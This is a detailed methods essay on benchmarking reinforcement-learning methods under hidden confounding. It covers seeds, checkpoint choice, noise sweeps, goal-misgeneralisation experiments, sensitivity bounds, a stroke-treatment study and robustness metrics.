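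Reveron-Fonseca's results suggest that sharing seed numbers can also fail to make the gap between two networks less variable. The two networks' scores had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points. If the scores were independent, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of √(8.7² + 8.2²) = 12.0. The published interval for the average gap, 20.8 to 29.5 points, implies a standard deviation of about 12.2. This is probably because the same seed produces different starting weights in networks of different shapes. Sharing the test maps still helped because it removed the maps' general difficulty from the comparison.

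In a confounded environment, the values of the hidden variable are also worth sharing across methods. Krishnamachari advises generating the external randomness once per seed, replaying it for every method, and using a separate random-number generator for each method's own choices. Giving SAC and DoSAC the same seed might not be enough to give them the same hidden values. DoSAC randomly draws an imagined previous state and action before choosing each real action, so it uses more random numbers per step than SAC. If the policy and the environment's noise shared one generator, the two methods would soon face different noise.

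### Choosing which checkpoint to test

Training produces a series of saved networks, called checkpoints, and the choice between them can bias a comparison. Li and colleagues trained each method five times and evaluated their Causal-DQN agents and the baselines every 100,000 steps, using ten episodes each time. They call the scores in their main table "best mean returns" in the text but "average evaluation returns" in the caption, so it is unclear whether the scores come from the last checkpoint or the best one.

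The score of the best checkpoint tends to overstate the policy's true return. Suppose a policy has the same true return at all ten checkpoints, and its individual episodes have a standard deviation of 500. The mean of ten episodes at each checkpoint then has a standard deviation of 158, and the highest of the ten means overstates the true return by about 243 points on average. If the researchers first average five runs at every checkpoint and then take the highest point of that curve, the excess is about 109 points. This raises the scores of all methods, but it raises them more for methods with noisier returns.

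This excess can't plausibly explain Causal-DQN's lead. With the demonstrator's performance scaled to 1, Causal-DQN had an interquartile mean of 1.02 over the twelve games, and the best baseline had 0.13. But an excess of a hundred points or more would matter for a lead like DoSAC's on Walker2d.

The simplest remedy is to test the final checkpoint of every run, as Reveron-Fonseca did in the first half of the study. In the second half, each run's best checkpoint on 32 validation maps was tested on 64 new maps. The new maps stayed sealed until the analysis plan was final.

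A test of confounding also requires a choice of validation environment. If the tester picks the checkpoint with the highest return in the clean environment, the result no longer shows what somebody with access only to the confounded environment would have obtained, because clean data influenced the choice of policy. To measure that, the tester should use validation episodes from the training condition for both checkpoint selection and tuning, and reserve the clean episodes for the final test.

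### Training length and tuning

The ranking of two methods can change during training. Reveron-Fonseca's LSTM overtook the network without memory only after about 100,000 of the 200,000 training steps, so a comparison that stopped halfway would not have shown its advantage.

Training length is a more serious issue for Causal-DQN. Li and colleagues stopped all methods at 1 million steps, citing limited time and computing power, but noted that the DQN baseline that learns by playing the masked games usually starts to improve only after 3 million steps. Its score of 0.13 therefore comes from before it had really begun to learn. The comparison is good evidence that Causal-DQN learns sooner with the demonstrator's help, but it does not show which method would eventually play better.

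Ideally, a tester trains every method until its learning curve is flat. When that takes too much compute, the tester can publish the curves and limit the claim to the chosen training budget. Vo and colleagues trained every method for 2 million steps on the three walking robots and 1 million on LunarLander, but readers can't tell from a table of final returns whether ACE was still improving on Walker2d.

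Equal numbers of environment steps don't guarantee equal amounts of learning either. Algorithms with a replay buffer use each recorded step many times. Tomilin and colleagues' version of SAC uses each step 16 times on average, and Li and colleagues' settings work out to about 26. A comparison should fix both the number of steps and the number of network updates, or at least report them.

Tuning can change a ranking even when the number of runs is adequate. In CRAX, one setting limits how far PPO changes its policy in a single update. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three algorithms on Point Push from between 25 and 34 to about 81, moving them from behind FOCOPS to ahead of it. Li and colleagues report thorough tuning, but readers also need to know how many settings they tried for each method.

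Reveron-Fonseca's procedure is easier to check. Reveron-Fonseca tried three learning rates for each of two of the new memory-free networks, using three tuning seeds that were not used in the final comparison, and chose the rate with the best average validation curve, following a rule written in advance. The LSTM kept its original rate, so any advantage from tuning went to the networks it was compared with and made its lead harder to establish.

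Testers also need a rule for failed runs. Krishnamachari advises defining the grounds for exclusion before seeing any results, never excluding a run because of its score, and reporting how many runs were excluded. It is fair to repeat a run because the computer crashed, but a run whose policy never learned to walk belongs in the average. When a restart and a memory shortage interrupted two of Reveron-Fonseca's runs, the repeats used the original seeds. The same seed reproduces the final weights exactly in that software, so repeating a run could not replace an unlucky result with a better one.

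## Setting the scale of confounder strength and running the sweep

A sweep needs a list of confounder strengths, but the same number can mean very different things in different experiments. Four scales are common.

| Scale | No misleading influence | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation σ of the noise added to actions | σ = 0 | No upper limit, though the motors' own limits may cap the effect |
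| Dependence of the demonstrator's choices on U (q in the two-armed game) | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
| Share α of training levels in which a misleading cue fails | α = 1 | α = 0 |
| Assumed bound Γ on how far U shifts the demonstrator's choices | Γ = 1 | No upper limit |

Only σ starts at zero and rises with confounder strength. A lower α means stronger confounding, because a cue that never fails in training is the most misleading. Γ is an assumption rather than a setting, and describes how much hidden confounding there might be in data already collected.

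The same number on one scale can also mean different confounder strengths on different tasks. In the two-armed game, a demonstrator with q = 0.9 makes the log overstate arm A's value by 0.24. If A paid with probability 0.55 or 0.45 depending on U, instead of 0.8 or 0.2, the error at the same q would be only 0.04. The σ scale has the same problem, and there the strength depends heavily on the details of the simulator.

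### Noise and the limits of the motors

Vo and colleagues trained with σ = 1 on all three walking robots. The reference pages for Gymnasium, the maintained successor to the library that supplied those robots, show how much the robots differ (Gymnasium's *Ant*, *Humanoid* and *Walker2D*). The figures on those pages are defaults for the current version.

| Robot | Joints | Action limits | Survival bonus per step | Control-cost weight |
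|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 8 | ±1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Humanoid | 17 | ±0.4 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Walker2d | 6 | ±1 | 1 | 0.001 |

A noise σ of 1 equals the action limit on Ant and Walker2d but is 2.5 times the limit on Humanoid. Even the strongest noise in the Ant sweep, σ = 2.4, is weaker relative to the action limit than the noise used to train Humanoid.

How an action outside the allowed range is handled depends on the wrapper, the code that adds noise to the action before passing it on. If the wrapper or the simulator clips actions, it replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. Humanoid's limits are ±0.4, so when a policy chooses an action near zero, normally distributed noise with σ = 1 pushes it to a limit about 69% of the time.

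The table gives the same calculation for other strengths. The last two columns show how much control the policy keeps. They give the average force the motor delivers when the policy's action is a full push, as a share of the full force.

| σ | Near-zero actions sent to a limit, Ant and Walker2d | Same, Humanoid | Full push delivered on average, Ant and Walker2d | Same, Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
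| 0.3 | 0.1% | 18% | 88% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 50% | 76% | 47% |
| 1.0 | 32% | 69% | 61% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 79% | 47% | 21% |
| 2.4 | 68% | 87% | 31% | 13% |

Because actions are clipped, raising σ brings the motors closer to making random full pushes in either direction, whatever the policy chooses. Beyond a certain point, extra noise changes little. On Ant, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.6 increases the typical (root-mean-square) disturbance to a near-zero action from 30% to 55% of the limit, while raising it from 2.1 to 2.4 increases the disturbance only from 87% to 88%. The degradation curve will therefore flatten at high σ even if no policy is robust. Without clipping, the disturbance would keep growing, and a flat curve would need another explanation.

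The DoSAC results on Humanoid look like this kind of saturation. When Vo and colleagues tested clean-trained policies under noise, DDPG (another standard algorithm), TD3, SAC, ACE and DoSAC all scored between 278 and 302. The same policies had scored between 663 and 3630 in the clean test. With a survival bonus of 5 per step, a robot earns 300 points by staying up for about 60 steps.

The bonus also casts doubt on the scores of two baselines. PPO and a variant called RPO score between 4.3 and 5.0 on Humanoid in all four train and test combinations, which is about one step's bonus. But an episode starts with the torso at a height of 1.4 metres and ends when it drops below 1.0, and free fall over that distance takes about 19 steps, so even a robot that collapsed at once should collect roughly 90 points in bonuses. Scores near 5 are hard to explain as ordinary episode returns and may be on a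 different scale.

A tester can avoid some of this by giving σ as a multiple of the action limit and stating where the clipping happens.

### Noise that costs points directly

Noise can lower the return without making the robot walk any worse. All three robots pay a control cost, a penalty for large actions equal to the weight in the table times the sum of the squared actions over all joints. If the wrapper hands the noisy action to the environment unclipped, and the environment calculates the cost from that action, then the expected cost on Ant is

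0.5 × E‖a + u‖² = 0.5‖a‖² + 0.5 × 8σ² = 0.5‖a‖² + 4σ²

The cross term vanishes because the noise has mean zero and does not depend on a. The second term, 4σ² per step, is the penalty from the noise alone, and every policy incurs it until the episode ends.

| Robot | Cost of the noise per step | At σ = 1 | At σ = 2.4 | Survival bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4σ² | 4.0 | 23.0 | 1 |
| Humanoid | 1.7σ² | 1.7 | 9.8 | 5 |
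| Walker2d | 0.006σ² | 0.006 | 0.035 | 1 |

On Walker2d the penalty is negligible. On Ant it exceeds the survival bonus once σ passes 0.5, so the best behaviour may change. At σ = 1, an ant that stood still throughout a 1,000-step episode would lose about 3,000 points, while one that tipped over immediately would finish near zero. A policy trained under such noise could learn to end the episode early.

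If the noisy action is clipped before the control penalty is computed, the noise adds less to the penalty. For a near-zero action on Ant at σ = 1, the penalty would be about 2.1 per step, and it could never exceed 4. If the environment computes the penalty only from the action the policy chose, the noise does not directly affect it.

Vo and colleagues do not specify which of these applies. All seven clean-trained methods had negative returns on noisy Ant, which is consistent with a penalty for the noise, but policies that choose large actions themselves would also lose points. Anyone who can run the code can easily check, because Gymnasium reports each part of the reward separately at every step. Plotting forward movement and control cost as two curves would show how much of a drop comes from walking badly and how much from the penalty for the noise.

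### Test-time sweeps and retraining sweeps

The tester next decides whether to train once or at every strength. In a test-time sweep, the tester trains policies at one strength and tests them at several, which shows how far conditions can drift from training before a given policy fails. In a retraining sweep, the tester trains new policies at each strength, which shows how well the training method works as the confounding gets worse.

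Retraining at each strength takes far more computation. With DoSAC's seven methods, five runs per method and eight strengths, a test-time sweep needs 35 training runs per robot and a retraining sweep needs 280. But in some environments only retraining shows any effect of confounder strength. In the two-armed game, q affects only the log, so a test-time sweep over q would give a flat line. The drop at q = 2/3 appears only if the tester makes a new log and trains a new learner at each q.

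A retraining sweep also needs a rule for choosing the test condition. If every policy is run on the same clean test, the curve shows the effect of training alone, whereas testing each policy at the confounder strength it was trained at mixes that effect with the difficulty of the test.

Vo and colleagues do not say outright whether they reused the trained policies in DoSAC's sweep or trained new ones at each noise strength. They write that they "evaluate with different noisy strengths", using σ from 0.3 to 2.4 in steps of 0.3 on the walking robots. The word "evaluate" and the single training strength they list for each task suggest a test-time sweep.

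The left end of the curves may show whether a sweep was run at test time or by retraining. As σ approaches zero, returns in a test-time sweep should approach the clean-test returns of noisy-trained policies, while those in a retraining sweep should approach the returns of clean-trained policies. For SAC on Ant, these values are 1553 and 496, respectively. They are also far apart for ACE on Walker2d.

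If the sweep varied the noise only at test time, most of it is extrapolation. The main tables cover σ = 0 and σ = 1.0, and only the points at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 lie between them. The other five, from 1.2 to 2.4, are stronger than any noise used in training. On LunarLander the listed strengths are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1.4 (presumably a misprint for 0.4), 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and everything above the training strength of 0.2 is extrapolation. If the policies were instead retrained at each strength and tested at that same strength, none of these points would be extrapolation.

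The robot grid also leaves out 0 and 1.0, the two strengths with published averages and standard errors. Including them would have taken little extra work and let readers check the curves against the tables. A sensible grid contains zero, the training strength and some points on each side of it, with extra points wherever a coarse pilot shows a steep change.

### How often a misleading cue has to fail

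The best example of a retraining sweep comes from research on goal misgeneralisation, where a policy stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The misleading cue is usually visible rather than hidden, and the tester varies how reliably it predicts the intended goal during training.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, normally at the far right. The agents learned to run to the end of the level, and they often ran past the coin when the researchers moved it. The researchers then trained other agents, varying the share of levels in which they placed the coin at random. Agents ignored the coin less often as that share increased, and 2%, the smallest nonzero share they tested, was enough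 to prevent the failure.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment but varied how far from the end of the level the coin could appear. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later found coins placed anywhere in it. This 20% is not comparable to the 2% in the first experiment, because there a few levels break the pattern completely, while here nearly every level breaks it slightly.

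Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, filled in the range below 2%. They built three small mazes in which a mouse can pursue a true goal or a proxy goal:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse earns a point for reaching the cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. The proxy goal is to reach the corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually sits on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish.
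- In Keys and Chests, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Training levels usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is a good idea. Test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that keeps gathering keys wastes its time.

A level is "distinguishing" if an agent pursuing the proxy goal could do badly in it. The strength setting α is the share of distinguishing levels in the training mix. The researchers varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1 and added 0 and 1 as reference points. They always tested on 256 distinguishing levels, so the test was equally difficult at every α. The plots show means and standard errors over several training runs, with eight runs for Cheese in the Corner.

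A simple bound explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. Scale the returns so that they lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on distinguishing levels, so its average loss in training is at most

(1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α

If training stops within ε of the best possible return and α is no larger than ε, such a policy may have a high enough return for training to stop there. The result shows that misgeneralisation is possible, but not that it is likely, because it doesn't account for which policies a neural network tends to learn.

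The proposed remedy is to train on levels where the policy has high regret, meaning the best possible return in the level minus the return the policy gets. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner. An adversary that picks high-regret levels should therefore keep choosing those levels until the mouse changes its behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mix of levels.

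They compared ordinary training on a fixed mix with two regret-based methods. PLR⊥ stores high-regret levels and replays them. ACCEL does the same and also randomly edits stored levels to produce similar ones. They ran both with two ways of estimating regret. The practical one treats the agent's highest return so far on a level as the best possible return. The other uses a maze-solving algorithm to compute the true best return, which is rarely possible outside a toy problem.

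With a fixed mix, policies pursued the wrong goal until α reached about 10% in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1% in Cheese in the Corner. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three mazes at every α above zero, while PLR⊥ with the practical estimate was the least robust of the regret-based combinations.

The result reversed only in Keys and Chests, where ordinary training beat ACCEL with the practical estimate. When chests are rare, the agent is unlikely to open most of them by luck, so its best past return was a poor guide to the best possible return. The adversary therefore failed to find high-regret levels, which the theorem assumes it can do.

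The result at α = 0 depends on whether the method can create distinguishing levels. PLR⊥ cannot, because it only replays levels that have already been sampled. ACCEL also edits levels, but in the main experiments the researchers chose edits that never turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When they allowed edits that could, ACCEL prevented the failure even at α = 0. So α = 0 means that the original training mix contains no distinguishing levels, but the agent may still train on some.

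These thresholds should not be applied to other tasks, since they already differ by a factor of about ten between two mazes with a mouse and a piece of cheese. Training length matters too, because at α = 0.00001 a run meets about ten exceptions in a million sampled levels and about a hundred in ten million. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that much longer training made the fixed mix slightly more robust in Cheese on a Dish.

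A middling average return may also come from a policy that works reliably in part of a maze and fails in the rest. In Cheese in the Corner, the researchers took one trained policy per setting and moved the cheese around a single maze. As α rose, the mouse found the cheese in a larger share of positions.

### Sweeping the demonstrator's bias

The behaviour policy is the natural thing to vary in offline learning. Study C in the survey by da Costa Cunha and colleagues varies it in three single-decision tasks: setting a medical dose, setting a price and bidding for an advertisement. A hidden variable U between 0 and 1 determines the best action, which is 1 − U for the dose and the price and U for the bid. The demonstrator acts on a biased estimate of U, and the size of that bias is the confounder strength. The log also contains a proxy Z, an unbiased but noisy reading of U.

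A policy that uses Z averaged 0.712 over the three tasks, compared with 0.432 for one that ignores it, and its lead was similar on each task. The researchers report that the lead widens as the bias grows, but they give the sweep only as a plot.

The data are still confounded at zero on this scale. A demonstrator with no bias knows U exactly and gives every patient the right dose, so the hidden variable determines the action and also affects the outcome. Every dose in the log would look perfect, because each went to the patient who needed it. The equivalent in the two-armed game is q = 1, the strongest setting. The confounding would disappear only if the demonstrator chose doses without regard to U.

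This makes the 65% improvement hard to attribute to a causal correction. A policy that sees Z can tailor the dose to each patient, while one that doesn't has to give everyone much the same dose, so the first would win even with an unbiased demonstrator. The printed algorithm also trains the policy to copy the logged actions, so it would presumably copy the demonstrator's bias too. It is unclear why its reward should hold up as that bias grows. If the method makes any adjustment besides using Z, it would be useful to test a third policy that sees Z but leaves that adjustment out.

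The study also used the log for off-policy evaluation, which means using data from one policy to predict how well another would perform. Using the proxy cut the average error from about 0.39 to 0.20, but the correlation between predicted and actual values was still only about 0.17, so such predictions would be a poor basis for choosing between policies.

### Assuming a strength when nobody can set one

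A hospital cannot collect its records again with the hidden variable switched off, so it has no clean environment for testing. The analyst can still ask how strong the confounding would have to be to overturn a conclusion. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) does this with a bound called Γ (gamma).

The log shows how often the demonstrator chose action a in state s, written π(a | s). The true probability π(a | s, u) may depend on the hidden value as well. Γ limits how far apart the two can be, measured in odds (the probability of choosing a divided by the probability of not choosing it):

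1/Γ ≤ [π(a | s, u) / (1 − π(a | s, u))] ÷ [π(a | s) / (1 − π(a | s))] ≤ Γ

At Γ = 1 the hidden variable has no effect on the choice. At Γ = 2 it can at most double or halve the odds of choosing an action. If the demonstrator chose action a half the time, the observed odds are 1, so the true odds lie between 1/2 and 2 and the true probability between 1/3 and 2/3.

Off-policy evaluation often weights each logged round by one over the probability of the action taken, so that rarely chosen actions count for more. With Γ = 2, the analyst knows only that the weight is between 1.5 and 3, so the policy's value has a range instead of a single estimate. Kallus and Zhou print the formulas for the lower and upper limits the wrong way round, so code that copies them will have the limits swapped.

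The two-armed game with q = 0.9 shows how such a range arises. Arm A appears in half the rounds and pays in 74% of those. The weights on the A rounds must average 2 because they make up half the log but must represent all of it. At Γ = 2, A's value is lowest when the unpaid rounds get the maximum weight of 3. They then represent 0.5 × 0.26 × 3 = 39% of all rounds, so A's value is 0.61. The minimum weight of 1.5 reduces their share to 19.5% and gives A its highest value, 0.805.

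| Γ | Range for the true chance of choosing A | Range for A's value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.68 to 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.61 to 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.46 to 0.84 |
| 9 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.41 to 0.86 |

Suppose the analyst knows that B gives an expected reward of 0.6 regardless of U. A looks better until Γ reaches about 2.1, after which the range for A's value includes values below 0.6. At q = 0.9, the demonstrator's true odds are 9 to 1 for one value of U and 1 to 9 for the other, so the correct Γ is 9. An analyst who assumed that a Γ of 2 was cautious enough would get a range that excludes A's true value of 0.5, and would wrongly recommend A.

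The right Γ cannot be determined from the log, for the same reason that confounding cannot be detected from it. The most useful figure to report is therefore the Γ at which the conclusion fails, here 2.1, along with an argument from domain knowledge about whether confounding that strong is plausible. The ranges are pessimistic because Γ limits only how U affects the choice, and the calculation assumes the worst about how U affects the reward.

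Kallus and Zhou extend this to tasks that go on indefinitely, where the weights also have to account for how often each policy visits each state. They find the lowest and highest long-run average reward consistent with the log and the chosen Γ. Their method requires that past actions do not influence the confounder. This holds for a patient's lifelong circumstances or a fresh random draw at every step, but not for the hidden thigh angle of a hopping robot, which the robot's own movements change. If past actions could influence the confounder in arbitrary ways, the range of rewards might become too wide to be useful.

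### A stroke-treatment gain that shrank

Sensitivity analysis can miss bias from a source other than the one it models. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) studied 44,894 stroke patients from a registry of 20 South Korean hospitals. The learner chose among six treatment strategies, mostly combinations of drugs that prevent blood clots, with or without a statin. The main reward was based on the patient's disability after three months, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

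Rhee trained policies offline and estimated their value with fitted Q-evaluation, which learns from the log how well a fixed policy would do. The result is the difference between the learned policy's estimated value and the physicians'. A difference of 0.167 equals one point on the disability scale, the smallest clinically important change.

| Reward | Estimated gain over physicians | 95% interval | p |
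|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, three months | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 | 0.048 |
| With a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 | 0.0002 |
| Three-month outcome corrected for prognosis | +0.0033 | −0.001 to +0.008 | 0.132 |
| Outcome and penalty both corrected | +0.0025 | −0.002 to +0.007 | 0.291 |
| Standard, one year (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | +0.006 to +0.020 | 0.001 |
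| One-year outcome corrected for prognosis | −0.0004 | −0.005 to +0.004 | 0.843 |

The correction subtracts a predicted disability score from the patient's final score. A separate model makes the prediction using the patient's condition before treatment. Suppose one patient has a predicted score of 4 and ends at 3, while another has a predicted score of 1 and ends at 2. The second patient has the better raw outcome because they are less disabled, but the first has the better corrected outcome because they did better than predicted.

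Rhee calls the problem reward-embedded confounding, in which the reward contains information about how ill the patient was initially and some of it is counted as a benefit of treatment in the evaluation. In a perfect evaluation, the subtraction would not change the comparison between two fixed policies, because both would lose the same amount on the same patients. The large change in the estimates suggests that the evaluation had not fully separated severity from treatment. The prediction model also used 743 patient features, while the learner's state had only 421, so the correction may have supplied information that the learner lacked.

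The one-year comparison isolates the effect of the correction better than the three-month one. The standard three-month reward includes an extra penalty for death and a bonus for a very good recovery. The corrected version drops both, which could explain part of the fall from 0.0069 to 0.0033. At one year, the two rewards differ only in whether Rhee subtracts an overall average or an individual prediction, and the gain disappears.

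Before the correction, the gain of 0.0101 had passed a sensitivity check with an E-value of 18.37. An E-value is how strongly an unmeasured confounder would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome, measured as a risk ratio, to explain away a result. According to Rhee, the check failed to detect the bias because it covers only variables outside the analysis, whereas this bias came through the reward.

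The conversion to an E-value is another reason for doubt. Rhee divided the gain by its standard error and exponentiated the result to get a risk ratio of about 9.4. That ratio depends on how clearly the gain differs from zero, not on how large it is. A gain only 6% as large as the smallest important difference therefore looked almost impossible to explain away. Rhee describes the conversion as approximate and non-standard, and the resulting E-value of 18.37 isn't comparable with those from ordinary medical studies.

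The learned policy could still be better than the physicians, despite the corrected results. Rhee estimates that the correction could remove up to 27% of a real benefit, but allowing for that would raise the three-month figure only from 0.0033 to about 0.0045. The study had 80% power to detect a gain of about 0.006 with the corrected three-month outcome, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The p-values are probably somewhat too low because they come from 15 evaluations that reuse the same patients. But any benefit within the corrected intervals would be less than 5% of a clinically important difference.

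## Reading degradation curves and comparing methods

A sweep gives each method a degradation curve, which plots average return against confounder strength. A curve's height and its slope are easy to confuse when someone calls a method robust. Suppose a tester runs two methods at four strengths:

| Strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1000 | 800 | 600 | 400 |
| Method B | 500 | 450 | 400 | 350 |

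A has the higher return at every strength tested, but it loses 600 points over the sweep while B loses only 150. A's lead starts at 500 and shrinks by 150 per unit of strength, so if both lines continue, it runs out at 500/150 = 3.3, just past the last strength tested. Either method could be called more robust, depending on whether robustness means a higher return or a smaller drop.

### What each summary measures

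| Summary | A | B | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return at strength 2 | 600 | 400 | Which method to use where the strength will be 2 |
| Average over the four strengths | 700 | 425 | Which to use if all four are equally likely |
| Share of clean return kept at strength 3 | 40% | 70% | Which holds on to more of its own performance |
| Strength at which half the clean return is gone | 2.5 | above 3 | How far conditions can worsen before a method works at half its usual level |
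| Lowest return from 0 to 3 | 400 | 350 | Which to use if the strength could be anything in that range |

B wins only on the two summaries that compare a method with its own clean return, where a low clean return is an advantage. An engineer choosing a policy for strength 3 should still pick A, because its return there is 400 and B's is 350. The share of clean return kept is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a method resists the confounder, or to anyone worried about strengths beyond those tested.

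An average over noise strengths can hide the fact that two curves cross. If the curves are straight lines, A has the higher average over any range that runs from 0 to less than 6.7, even though B is better at every strength above 3.3. A plain average also depends on which strengths the tester chose. Five of the eight strengths in DoSAC's robot sweeps are above the training strength, so an average over that grid would mostly reflect performance under stronger noise than the main experiments used.

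B's line would reach a return of 250 at strength 5 if extended, but nobody tested B there, so its half-loss strength should stay listed as "above 3". A fixed target can also reverse which method looks better. If a robot needs a return of at least 450 to be useful, A is good enough up to strength 2.75 and B only up to strength 1.

Rankings also depend on the summary statistic when researchers pool many tasks. Agarwal and colleagues plotted the share of runs that beat each score on a large Atari benchmark, and found that the curves for different algorithms often cross. The algorithm IQN seemed better than Rainbow at reaching scores more than twice the human level, but worse at reaching lower ones.

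### How image benchmarks separated robustness from accuracy

Researchers who test image classifiers had the same difficulty, because a more accurate classifier usually does better on damaged images as well. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and sensor noise, to a standard set of test photographs at five levels of severity. For each kind, they added up a network's error rates over the five levels and divided by the total for AlexNet, an older network:

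corruption error = Σ_s E(s) / Σ_s E_AlexNet(s)

This measures height. To measure decline, they first subtracted each network's error rate on clean images:

relative corruption error = Σ_s [E(s) − E(clean)] / Σ_s [E_AlexNet(s) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

Hendrycks and Dietterich averaged corruption error and relative corruption error over the 15 corruptions and expressed each as a percentage of AlexNet's, so AlexNet scores 100 on both and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later network, has a clean error rate of 23.9%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. Its corruption error is 76.7, so it also makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images. But its relative corruption error is 105.0, which means corruption adds slightly more mistakes than it does for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the apparent gain in robustness.

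Like method A, ResNet-50 has higher accuracy throughout, but its accuracy falls further as the images are corrupted. A third network, DenseNet-121, does slightly worse than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% error) but better on both corruption measures (73.4 and 92.8). The curves for these two networks cross, so DenseNet-121 is the better choice for badly corrupted images despite its lower clean accuracy.

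A drop measured in points still penalises the better classifier, which has further to fall. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, dealt with this by asking how large a drop is normal for a given accuracy. They tested 204 classifiers. From the 78 with no special robustness training, they fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy on a shifted test set from accuracy on the standard one. Effective robustness is the amount by which a classifier beats that prediction:

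ρ = acc_shifted − β(acc_standard)

In their example, one classifier's accuracy drops from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on the shifted set, and another's drops from 90% to 76%. The second scores one point higher on the shifted set, but it lost 14 points and the first lost 5. If ordinary classifiers with 90% standard accuracy typically reach 80% on the shifted set, the second is unusually fragile despite its higher score.

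Taori and colleagues added relative robustness, which is a modified classifier's accuracy on the shifted test minus the original classifier's. They argue that a useful modification should have both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness. On a test with sets of similar video frames, classifiers trained to resist deliberately misleading images had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. Their accuracy fell unusually little given where it started, but the unmodified classifiers were still more accurate on the hard frames.

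### What robust reinforcement-learning benchmarks report

Benchmarks for robust reinforcement learning have mostly focused on providing varied disturbances. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers over sixty tasks in which a tester can disturb the agent's observations, rewards and actions, or the environment itself.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, pay more attention to scoring. They tested 20 algorithms, 14 of them designed for robustness, under 220 disturbed conditions. To combine tasks, they rescaled each return R between two reference returns that are the same for every algorithm:

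S = 100 × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

For most tasks, R_min is a random policy's return. R_max varies more and may be an expert's return, the maximum possible reward or a trained reference agent's return. On the lunar-lander task, R_max is 136.9, about half of SAC's return in the DoSAC experiments, so a score of 100 is not always the maximum.

Chen and colleagues grouped the conditions into four levels of severity. The robust algorithms led the standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level and by 5.1 at the most severe. Like method A, they scored higher at both levels but lost about five points more between them. Any lead has to shrink if severe conditions push every policy towards the same low score, so the larger loss need not mean that robust training makes policies more fragile.

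They also report each family's gain in two ways. Offline algorithms that learn a generative model of the environment beat the average standard algorithm by 9.8 points, but most of that gain came from IQL, the standard algorithm on which all of them were built. These algorithms beat IQL itself by only 2.5 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 4.9.

Chen and colleagues separately tested a robot policy that works from camera images. At the most severe levels, it kept 95% of its performance under altered gravity and 33% when the images were blurred. They trained only one such policy, so these figures don't measure how much the result would vary between training runs. They also marked on each curve the disturbance strength they had measured on a real robot. For delays and for noise in the commands, this was the second of the four levels. Readers can then look up the return at that strength and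 give less weight to the most severe levels.

In *OmniPiano*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot hands to play the piano and plotted reward during training under six kinds of disturbance, with a clean curve for reference. Disturbed actions and displaced starting positions lowered the reward most. This ranking depends on how large they made each disturbance, because there is no natural common scale for comparing a displaced hand with a change in gravity.

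### What bends a curve

Real degradation curves are rarely straight. One reason is that once a policy has lost all useful control, a stronger confounder barely lowers its return, which settles near that of a random policy under the same conditions. A shared low score also distorts the ratio of noisy to clean return. Five clean-trained methods all scored around 300 on noisy Humanoid, but DoSAC kept only 8% of its clean return because that return was the highest of the five, while DDPG, which had the lowest, kept 45%.

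It is hard to compare methods at a perturbation strength where they all fail. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) used curves for strengths from 0.1 to 0.5 to choose the strengths for its main tests. On Ant, returns fell below zero at 0.5, and the paper treats this as a sign that the perturbation was strong enough. That is reasonable for showing that policies can fail. To find out which method fails less, testers need a strength at which some methods still work, and they should choose it using pilot runs that are excluded from the comparison.

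A degradation curve can start flat when scores are already near the task's ceiling. On LunarLander, SAC, TD3 and DoSAC score between 268 and 283 in every combination of clean and noisy training and testing, probably because the task leaves little room to do better. One of them may tolerate much more noise than the others, but this would only show under stronger noise.

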